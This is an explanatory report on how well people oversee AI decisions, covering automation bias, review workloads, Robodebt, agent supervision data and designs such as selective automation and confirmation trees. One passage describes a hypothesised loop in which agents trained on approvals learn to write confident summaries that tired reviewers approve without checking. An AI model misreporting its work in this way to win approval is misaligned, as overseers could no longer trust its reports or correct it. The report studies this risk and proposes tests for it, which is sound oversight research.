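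Better AI can lead people to put less effort into their own judgement. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each and gave them AI of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse AI, whose extra alertness more than made up for the weaker advice.

Aghion and Tirole's model of authority predicts similar behaviour from sensible people, who gain less from checking a better adviser, so laziness may not be the explanation. The employer may still object, because the recruiter saves the effort while the employer is left with a bad hire. Alternatively, people's expectations of the AI may matter more than its quality. If people concentrate because they believe their AI is mediocre, a warning might have the same effect without making the advice worse. The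 bank could test this by giving all its officers the same model and varying what it tells them about the error rate.

Reduced effort doesn't explain the radiology experiment well. The radiologists took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's predictions, so they were still making an effort. They combined two sources of evidence badly, and a reminder to pay attention wouldn't correct that.

Time pressure probably makes over-reliance worse. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, links automation bias to time pressure and heavy workloads. It notes that organisations often introduce AI to reduce the burden on clinicians, but clinicians only get that benefit if they check less carefully. In the hiring experiment, four minutes for five CVs left little time for reflection, but everyone had the same limit, so the results don't show how much of the effect it caused. The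 bank could measure the effect of time pressure by randomly giving officers four minutes for some files and ten for others.

The fourth mechanism is *cover*, the protection from blame that a recommendation gives when a decision goes wrong. Albright argues that a judge who releases a defendant on an algorithm's recommendation risks less damage to her reputation if he is arrested again. She may therefore follow the recommendation even if she learns nothing new about him from it.

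A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the officer gets one point of credit with her manager for a loan that is repaid. She loses two points for a bad loan that the model recommended and ten for one that she approved against its advice. She is sure that the electrician has a 14% chance of not repaying, whatever the model recommends. Approving him is then worth

- 0.86 × 1 − 0.14 × 2 = +0.58 points if the model recommends approval;
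- 0.86 × 1 − 0.14 × 10 = −0.54 points if the model recommends refusal.

The loan officer approves the applicant in the first case and refuses him in the second, although her opinion of him is the same in both. More time, better training or a clearer explanation from the model wouldn't change her choice. To change it, the bank would have to treat her mistakes differently, for example by judging her overrides on what she knew at the time and across many loans. It would also have to look for good applicants she refused, because she currently faces no consequences for a wrong refusal.

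## What can people still catch when the system decides or acts?

Once an AI system makes or carries out decisions itself, people can change the result only by noticing a mistake and stopping or reversing it. Their chances of doing so depend on what they know about each case, how much time they have and whether they can undo the action.

### Approval, veto and notice

Levels 5 to 7 of the ten-level list correspond to *approval* before the system acts, a *veto* within a set time, and *notice* afterwards. The table compares these three arrangements at the hypothetical bank.

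| | Approval | Veto within two hours | Notice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the officer must know | Whether this decision is right | Which pending decisions to open, and whether they are right | That something went wrong, and how to reverse it |
| Time she has | As long as the applicant will wait | Two hours | Until reversing it costs too much |
| If she does nothing | The application waits | The decision takes effect | The decision stands |
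| Undoing a mistake | Nothing to undo yet | Nothing to undo until the two hours end | Fairly easy for a refusal, hard for a loan the customer has spent |

In a 40-hour week, the bank's 1,000 applications arrive at 25 an hour. An officer who spends four minutes on each can read 15 an hour. Requiring her approval for every decision has the advantage of exposing the shortage of staff, because the queue grows by ten an hour and her manager will soon notice. If decisions take effect unless she vetoes them, ten an hour go through unread and no queue forms. If she is only notified after the system acts, the same number go unread, and the bank may already have paid out the loans.

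A growing queue also pressures the officer to approve faster, until her approval means very little. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported such a case for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Software at Cigna, an American health insurer, picked out claims that didn't match its list of accepted diagnoses, and company doctors signed the denials in bulk. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

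Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software was a simple sorting tool without AI, that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge didn't decide whether the denials were wrong.

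Telling people what a system has done helps only if they can still repair the damage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when an AI agent takes irreversible actions or works faster than people can follow. The bank could avoid some of this by holding each loan payment for a few hours, so that someone could stop it before the money is sent. Customers would wait longer, and the delay would help only if someone used it to check the loans.

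### The arithmetic of review

Suppose another reviewer at the bank checks software that decides requests for higher card limits. The software makes 500 decisions a day, 1% of them wrong, and she catches 40% of the errors. The number that get through each day is

decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 500 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 3.

The bank then extends the software to more customers, and she has 5,000 decisions a day to check. In an eight-hour day, her time for each one drops from 58 seconds to less than six. If her catch rate falls to 10%, the number of errors that get through is

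5,000 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 45.

She now catches five errors a day instead of two, but 45 get through instead of three. A manager who counts only her corrections might conclude that her work has improved. If she had still caught 40% of errors, 30 would have got through, so the higher volume accounts for 27 of the 42 additional missed errors and her lower catch rate for the other 15.

Nine more reviewers could restore the old pace, but even if they all caught 40% of the errors, 30 a day would still get through. The bank could get back to three a day with better software. If the reviewer caught 10% of the errors, the software's error rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.067%. With no reviewer, it would have to fall to 0.06%, so a reviewer working at six seconds per decision adds very little protection.

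### Rare errors and too little time

A reviewer can catch a smaller share of errors even when her workload stays the same. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined the work left to human operators when a factory or aircraft is mostly automated. She cited vigilance experiments and wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Employers sometimes make operators keep a log to stay alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

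Raising a concern is also less rewarding when errors are rare. Suppose the card reviewer checks 500 decisions a day and queries 5% of the correct ones. She raises about 25 false alarms a day and finds about two real errors. If the software improves until only 0.1% of its decisions are wrong, she still raises about 25 false alarms a day but finds only about one real error a week. Her colleagues will probably ask her to query fewer decisions, and she may well agree.

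Bainbridge described another problem that arises when an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do. The operator can't check in real time whether a faster machine that considers more factors is following its rules. She can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, although the organisation has already concluded that her judgement is worse than the computer's. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is perhaps too strong for lending. An officer can still notice that a file contains another person's records, or phone the electrician and learn about his illness, although these checks take more than six seconds.

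In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missile crews had little time to catch the system's rare errors. In March, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft that the system had classified as an incoming missile, killing both people aboard. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. In April, another Patriot missile destroyed an American Navy jet and killed its pilot.

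In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, which gave the Patriot batteries millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. At that volume, a one-in-a-million error becomes likely. The board also found that the system operated largely automatically, which suited defence against heavy missile attacks, and recommended more operator control. More control would have helped only if the crews also had better information, since a crew with a minute to decide and a wrong label on the screen has little basis for correcting it.

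### Loss of practice

People need practice to recognise a bad decision, and automation takes much of that practice away. Bainbridge argued that operators develop useful knowledge of a process by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they recall this knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. She worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had learned through manual work, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. The bank's current officers have approved and refused thousands of applicants themselves, but an officer who joins next year might only watch the software decide.

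Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors lost skill after they began working with AI. Four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced.

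The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

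The study can't show that using AI caused the fall, because the two periods may have differed in other ways. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that other differences between patients probably remained. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. Doctors may have been more hurried in the second period, since the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after AI was introduced.

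Three months would also be a surprisingly short time in which to lose a skill built up over 28 years. The doctors may have kept their knowledge but changed how they looked at the image. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when they used this kind of software. A habit of waiting for the software's mark would lower detection on days without the software, but a reminder might correct that habit more easily than it would restore a lost skill.

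*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, however, calls the study's results a reassuring signal about the same kind of software. To help settle whether AI erodes doctors' skills, a trial could randomly assign some doctors to work without it for a year, then test all of them without it.

Relying on a system can also make people worse at spotting errors while they are still using it. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that participants in his research relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors. This matters more for the bank's veto than how well people perform without the software, because the officer will be looking at the software's output when she has to object.

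### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme left it to the people who received the debts to catch errors. Before the scheme, government officers compared tax and benefit records and each year reviewed the 20,000 or so files with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for exact payment dates. From September 2016, an online system sent out 20,000 notices a week. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme described what happened next in its report, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes at length.

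If a recipient didn't explain a difference between the two records, the system spread the income an employer had reported evenly over the employment period, which was often a whole year. For example, someone might earn 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half a year, then earn nothing and receive benefits for the other half. The system would count 1,000 dollars of income for every fortnight of the year, including those when the person earned nothing. It could then demand repayment of benefits the person had been fully entitled to.

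Recipients could in principle prevent a debt based on averaged income by replying. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Letters went to old addresses, and officials had left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would reply online. Some recipients needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Others logged on and confirmed their annual income without knowing that the system would average it. By late January 2017, 76% of those in the online phase, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging.

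AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts and notifying people of them. The Commission also concluded that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

Putting reviewers back would not have been enough. The system followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data, and its averaging rule conflicted with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. A reviewer who checked only the software's arithmetic would have approved all of these debts. To catch the error, she would have needed the payslips and the authority to reject the method.

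People did catch the mistake, and by January 2017 newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. The Commission found that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Ministers instead maintained that the system hadn't changed and that they were recovering taxpayers' money. The scheme continued in various forms, running for four years in total. A later Australian Government called the scheme a "gross betrayal" and accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

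### Supervising AI agents

Approving every action of an AI agent quickly becomes tedious. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

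Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. It argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

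The interruption rate shows that people are paying some attention, but it doesn't measure the share of errors they catch. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, on which agents make more mistakes. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' requests, which is equally hard to interpret. Users caught every bad request if the 7% they rejected were the only bad ones, but they missed almost half if they should have rejected another 5% of all requests.

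In a separate sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude itself made these ratings, and it could see only part of each customer's system. If each action in a 100-step task had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the task would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. Real actions aren't independent, and most tasks probably include no irreversible actions, but an organisation should measure the share of tasks that include one as well as the share of actions that are irreversible.

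Software companies usually have another developer review each proposed change to the code, called a pull request, before it goes in. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the number of pull requests per developer had roughly doubled. Other things in the company had changed as well, so the researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

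Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table applies the company's review rates to every 100 pull requests it had in early 2025.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

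People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment, which suggests a limit to how much code one person can examine closely. Automated review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is a point in favour of the new arrangement, but He and colleagues caution that counting reversals misses many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The company was also unusually well suited to AI because it had many new projects and unlimited budgets for the tools. Reviewers still scrutinised the agents' work, since pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20%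 longer from first review to completion.

Review has declined similarly in open-source projects, though not among all contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 224 organisations that develop AI software publicly. People reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, typically by 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, so it seems to come from a small number of very productive contributors. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. An organisation could therefore learn more from identifying its busiest users of agents than from an average review rate.

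### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans and reports faster than she can read them, so she starts to approve requests out of fatigue. Because she does less of the underlying work herself, she also gradually loses the knowledge she needs to judge it.

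Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. The next round of training then includes more of these approvals. They describe this as a possible feedback loop and don't measure it in a working product. A developer could test for it by checking whether each new version of an agent gets more approvals for plans with known errors.

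One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions within a long plan, which is much harder to follow. Anthropic's figures give the objection some support, since experienced users seem to change how they supervise, but it is still unknown whether they supervise better. Giving new and experienced users the same tasks with the same hidden errors would help to find out.

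Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records help, but think they won't solve the problem, because a tired person may not read them and they can't change an employer's targets. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures. An agent could finish a logical piece of work before asking for review, instead of asking about each small step. Employers could schedule breaks, have people regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding reviewers for volume.

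Like Neely, they suggest testing reviewers with known errors. For the card reviewer, this would measure her catch rate, which is otherwise a guess. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers about the tests in advance should avoid most of that problem. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse the results in performance ratings.

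### When supervision by exception works

In *supervision by exception*, people handle only the cases that an alarm, a rule or the system itself flags. This can work well, but Bainbridge's advice for factories shows that it depends on the kind of failure. She recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive. A person can take over if the process can run safely for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a dangerous failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and it shouldn't be built if engineers can't provide one.

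Someone also has to notice the failure. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. Faulty code often fails a test or crashes, whereas a wrongly refused loan produces no such signal. Programmers can also usually restore the previous version. These advantages may partly explain why reversals stayed flat at the company He and colleagues studied, even though people reviewed a smaller share of the changes.

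The people who handle the exceptions need practice as well. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if manual control is impractical. This practice reduces the savings expected from automation. She points out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

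The bank could let its software approve small standard loans and notify an officer, if the bank can absorb the losses and missed payments reveal a bad batch early enough to stop the next one. For larger loans, it could hold the money until an officer has read the file, and limit how many files she gets in a day. Officers need to audit a random sample of refusals, since neither missed payments nor a delay in releasing money will reveal a wrong refusal. If they decide the sampled applications without seeing the software's answer, the audit will also keep them in practice.

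## Which division of work between person and system gives the most accurate decisions?

Organisations can combine people and AI systems in several ways. The most common is *advice*, in which the person sees the system's answer and then decides. With *selective automation*, the system decides some cases alone and people decide the rest, as when a bank lets software approve small loans and sends larger ones to an officer. An organisation can also collect independent judgements from a person and a system and combine them by a fixed rule, or have the person commit to an answer before seeing the system's.

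Selective automation and independent judgement have both produced more accurate decisions than plain advice in tests, but most of these tests were online tasks and simulations where researchers knew the right answers. The results are consistent with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

### When should the software decide alone?

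*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) gives a rule for choosing which cases to automate. The rule starts from the AI's estimate, x, of the probability that a statement is true or that a borrower will fail to repay. This estimate must be *calibrated*, which means that about 14 in 100 of the applicants with an estimate of 14% fail to repay.

Software that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). V(x) is the chance that a person is right after seeing x. It reflects everything she knows about such cases and every mistake she makes in using the estimate. For the most accurate decisions, the organisation should automate a case if

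max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

Here are two applications at the hypothetical bank, with invented values for V(x).

| | Electrician | Café owner |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of non-payment, x | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Chance that the software alone is right | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Chance that the officer is right, V(x) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| More accurate | Software | Officer |

The officer could match the software on the electrician's application by always picking the answer it estimates is more likely. If she does worse, she must be misusing the estimate or her own information. A perfectly rational officer would never do worse, so the rule would never replace her.

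Accuracy gives equal weight to approving a bad loan and refusing a good one, but these mistakes cost a bank different amounts. The electrician, with a 14% risk of default, will probably repay, so the most accurate software would approve him. But the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 12%, which makes sense if a bad loan loses about 7.3 times what a good one earns. At that ratio, approving everyone with a 14% risk would lose money.

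The method also works with other goals, so the bank could define V(x) as the average profit from the officer's decisions. Suppose that, among applicants at 14%, she approves 80% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't. She is right 79% of the time, as in the table. Measured in units of the profit on one good loan, her decisions earn

0.86 × 0.80 − 0.14 × 0.30 × 7.3 = 0.38 per applicant.

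Refusing every applicant at 14% earns nothing, and approving them all loses 0.16 per applicant. The bank should therefore automate the decision on the electrician's application if it wants the most correct predictions, but give it to the officer if it wants the most profit.

### Five designs in one experiment

Agarwal and his co-authors tested their method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements from a database built from Wikipedia. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had no internet access in the experiment. They could search the web themselves, earned money for correct answers and learned the right answer after each statement.

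Participants were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as if they had always followed GPT-4o (73.3%). But they did better than GPT-4o when it was uncertain, and were right 62% of the time when it gave a probability of 50%. GPT-4o alone was more accurate when it was more confident, giving a probability below 33% or above 69%.

The researchers used these results to predict how well five designs would work. In September 2024 they tested the predictions on new participants, who each judged 40 statements, eight under each design. In the times below, automated statements count as taking no time.

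| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides confident cases; people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Software decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
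| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

When people decided everything, seeing the exact probability raised their accuracy by 3.4 points. Once the software handled the confident cases, showing the probability for the others added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The remaining probabilities were fairly close to 50%, so people learned little from them. People still improved accuracy, since the best design was 1.6 points more accurate than full automation. The largest practical benefit of selective automation was probably saving time, as it cut human work by more than half.

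Combining the AI's probability with the participant's answer in a better way would hardly have improved accuracy. The researchers calculated that a statistical model using both would be right 75.3% of the time, barely more than the best design they tested.

Participants were overconfident, and 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas giving the AI's probability its proper weight would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier X-ray experiment instead gave the AI too little weight. Professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, so the bank would have to measure V(x) for its own officers.

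The predictions were accurate to within 1.6 points, even though the method makes the strong assumption that V(x) depends only on the probability a person sees, not on how the designer chose which cases to show her. People without AI did slightly better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also a little easier for them. At a bank, selective labels would also make V(x) harder to measure.

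### How a better model changes the answer

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They ran it on 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with the V(x) they measured in the first stage.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
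| Best selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people would check 455 of every 1,000 statements and add about 23 correct answers, or one for every 20 checks. With Sol, they would check 139 and add about four correct answers, or one for every 35 checks. Giving people the final say on every statement would now make the results 3.4 points worse than using Sol alone.

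These figures for Sol are forecasts, because no participants saw its probabilities. People might respond differently to a model they know to be better. A gain of four statements in 1,000 is also too small to trust, because some of the database's labels are wrong or ambiguous. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found this problem in 12 of them.

### Learning which cases to hand over

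The rule for V(x) treats cases with the same probability alike. The bank's officer may be much better than the model at judging self-employed applicants, whom she can phone, but no better at judging employees, even when the model gives both groups a risk of 14%. *Learning to defer* trains software to recognise such differences. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem.

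The system has two parts, as *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) explains. A *classifier* predicts the answer, and a *rejector* chooses whether to use that prediction or pass the case to a person. Developers train them on past cases that include both the outcome and the person's own decision. The aim is to minimise

(cases the software keeps and gets wrong) + (cases it passes on and the person gets wrong).

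Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the best rule for dividing cases passes one to a person only if the classifier's expected error on it is higher than the person's. Suppose an officer is wrong about 20% of employees and 9% of the self-employed, while the model is wrong about 14% of each group. The system should then decide the employees' cases itself and pass those of the self-employed to the officer.

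A raw count of mistakes is hard to minimise by computer, because a small adjustment to a model usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore train the system on a smoother measure, and prove that, in the ideal case, minimising it produces the same rule as minimising the number of mistakes. Later versions can choose between several people, so the bank could send the electrician to the officer with the best record on tradespeople.

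The usual approach assumes that a person's accuracy stays the same whatever the system sends or shows her. In the fact-checking experiment, a designer relying on people's performance without AI would have expected 61% accuracy on statements that GPT-4o rated as probably false, but participants got 73% of them right once they saw a rough probability. The bank would also need many past decisions by each officer, with known outcomes, and would have to retrain the system as staff left or improved.

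### Independent judgements and a tie-break

Selective automation removes people from many decisions. A hybrid confirmation tree keeps a person in every decision but doesn't show that person the AI's answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

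Suppose every person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the tie-breaker is right too:

accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp.

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, this gives 0.560 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826. The first person and the AI disagree in

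p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.14 + 0.24 = 38% of cases.

For 1,000 applications, the tree would need 1,380 readings by officers and get 826 decisions right. The AI alone would get 800 right and a single officer 700. A majority vote among three officers would get 784 right and need 2,420 readings, because two officers would read every application and the third would read the 420 on which they disagreed.

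The final answer differs from the AI's only when both people contradict it. They correct the AI in 9.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7) and wrongly overrule it in 7.2% (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3), a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. When two such people agree, they are right 84.5% of the time. An AI more accurate than that does better without them. If the AI were 90% accurate, the tree's final answers would be only 86.8% accurate.

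Shared mistakes reduce the benefit, as they do when two radiologists read the same mammogram. Berger and his co-authors found in simulations that the tree works best when people and the AI are about equally accurate and don't make the same decisions too often. They also tested it on six sets of real judgements, about skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. The tree was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

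### The tree compared with advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary advice in 10 existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, examining bowel growths, detecting fake hotel reviews and judging news headlines. For each case, the researchers calculated what the tree would have decided with every possible pair of people who had worked without AI. They compared these decisions with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice.

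The tree was more accurate than advised people in all 10 datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Its accuracy was 10.4 points higher than theirs when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

The difference comes from how each design settles disagreements. The table applies the average rates to 1,000 cases.

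| | Cases | Right after advice | Right after a tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

People who had already formed a view mostly kept it, even when they should have changed it. The tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, and they agreed with a correct AI about twice as often as people who did. They also agreed with it in more than half of the cases where it was wrong, probably because those cases were hard for people too.

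Following the AI in all 340 disagreements would also have given 210 correct answers. These figures are rounded averages, and the tree beat the AI alone in some datasets. But much of the tree's advantage over advice seems to come from following a good AI more often, which an organisation could do without a second reader.

Explanations didn't close the gap. In 16 conditions, people received an explanation as well as, or instead of, the AI's answer. The tree was more accurate in 11 of these, about equal in two and worse in three. The three where it was worse all involved fake hotel reviews, which people working alone spotted only 51% of the time. That is little better than chance, so they were of little use as tie-breakers.

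The choice of tie-breaker also matters among more capable people. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate third of participants did 17 points better when one of the most accurate people broke their ties than when they received advice. The most accurate third did 2.9 points worse than with advice when someone from the least accurate third broke their ties. The bank could therefore have junior officers read first and save its senior officers for disagreements.

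A second reader was needed for 22% of book reviews and 49% of hotel reviews. The researchers paired judgements that people had already made, so the study can't show how staff would behave if the tree were in use. A first reader might take less care if she knew a colleague would settle disagreements. The second reader might also guess which answer came from the AI, so the bank should hide both earlier answers from her.

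One advantage of the tree is that it could help the bank notice if the model gets worse. In the example with 70% and 80% accuracy, if the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, the disagreement rate would rise from 38% to 46%, which the bank could see in its records. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, few physicians reported that their AI was failing.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

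*Cognitive forcing* makes people think about a case before they rely on an AI, for example by having them record their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues argued in 2021 that it can reduce over-reliance. The same person can settle any disagreement with the AI, so this design doesn't need a second person to review the case.

Later results on judging first are mixed. It didn't protect physicians in the heart-sound experiment, although other research found that it made people defer less to an AI. In four of the datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, people answered before they saw the AI's answer, and the tree still did better. Across all 10 datasets, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. Committing to an answer first may lead people to keep bad judgements as well as good ones, so it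 should help most where the person is at least as accurate as the AI.

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, in which the person first lists the answers she thinks possible, and the software then removes unlikely ones and adds others. Designers set how often the software may remove a right answer that she listed and how often it must add one that she missed.

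For example, suppose a doctor's lists contain the right diagnosis in 900 of 1,000 cases. If the software wrongly removes it in 5% of those cases and adds it in 70% of the other 100, the edited lists contain it in 855 + 70 = 925 cases. Noorani and her co-authors found that their edited lists could be shorter than those of the person or the AI alone, more likely to contain the right answer, or both. But someone still has to choose from the list. The limits also hold only if new cases resemble the ones used to set them. That may change once people adapt to the software, so the researchers built a second version that adjusts its cut-offs as outcomes arrive.

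### When the person and the AI know the same things

Double counting, as seen in the radiologists' estimates, can make advice worse than no advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when this happens. It treats the evidence about a case as many small clues, some known to the person, some to the AI and some to both. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses 30 clues about the electrician and the officer knows 20 of them, λ is 2/3. She double counts those 20 because she treats all 30 as new.

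More clues make a judgement more precise. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows in advance, τ_H that of the officer's clues and τ_A that of the model's. The expected squared errors are

- officer alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H);
- model alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A);
- officer with the model: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The λ term penalises overlap. When τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is 2/3, the errors are as follows.

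| Precision of the model's clues | Officer alone | Model alone | Officer with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the officer's | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Equal to the officer's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1.4 times the officer's | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The weak model makes the officer's judgement slightly worse, while the model that is as good as she is improves it. The strong model is more accurate alone than with her. If she already had fewer than half of the model's clues, even a weak model would improve her judgement. If she already had more than 75% of them, the two together would never be more accurate than the better of them alone.

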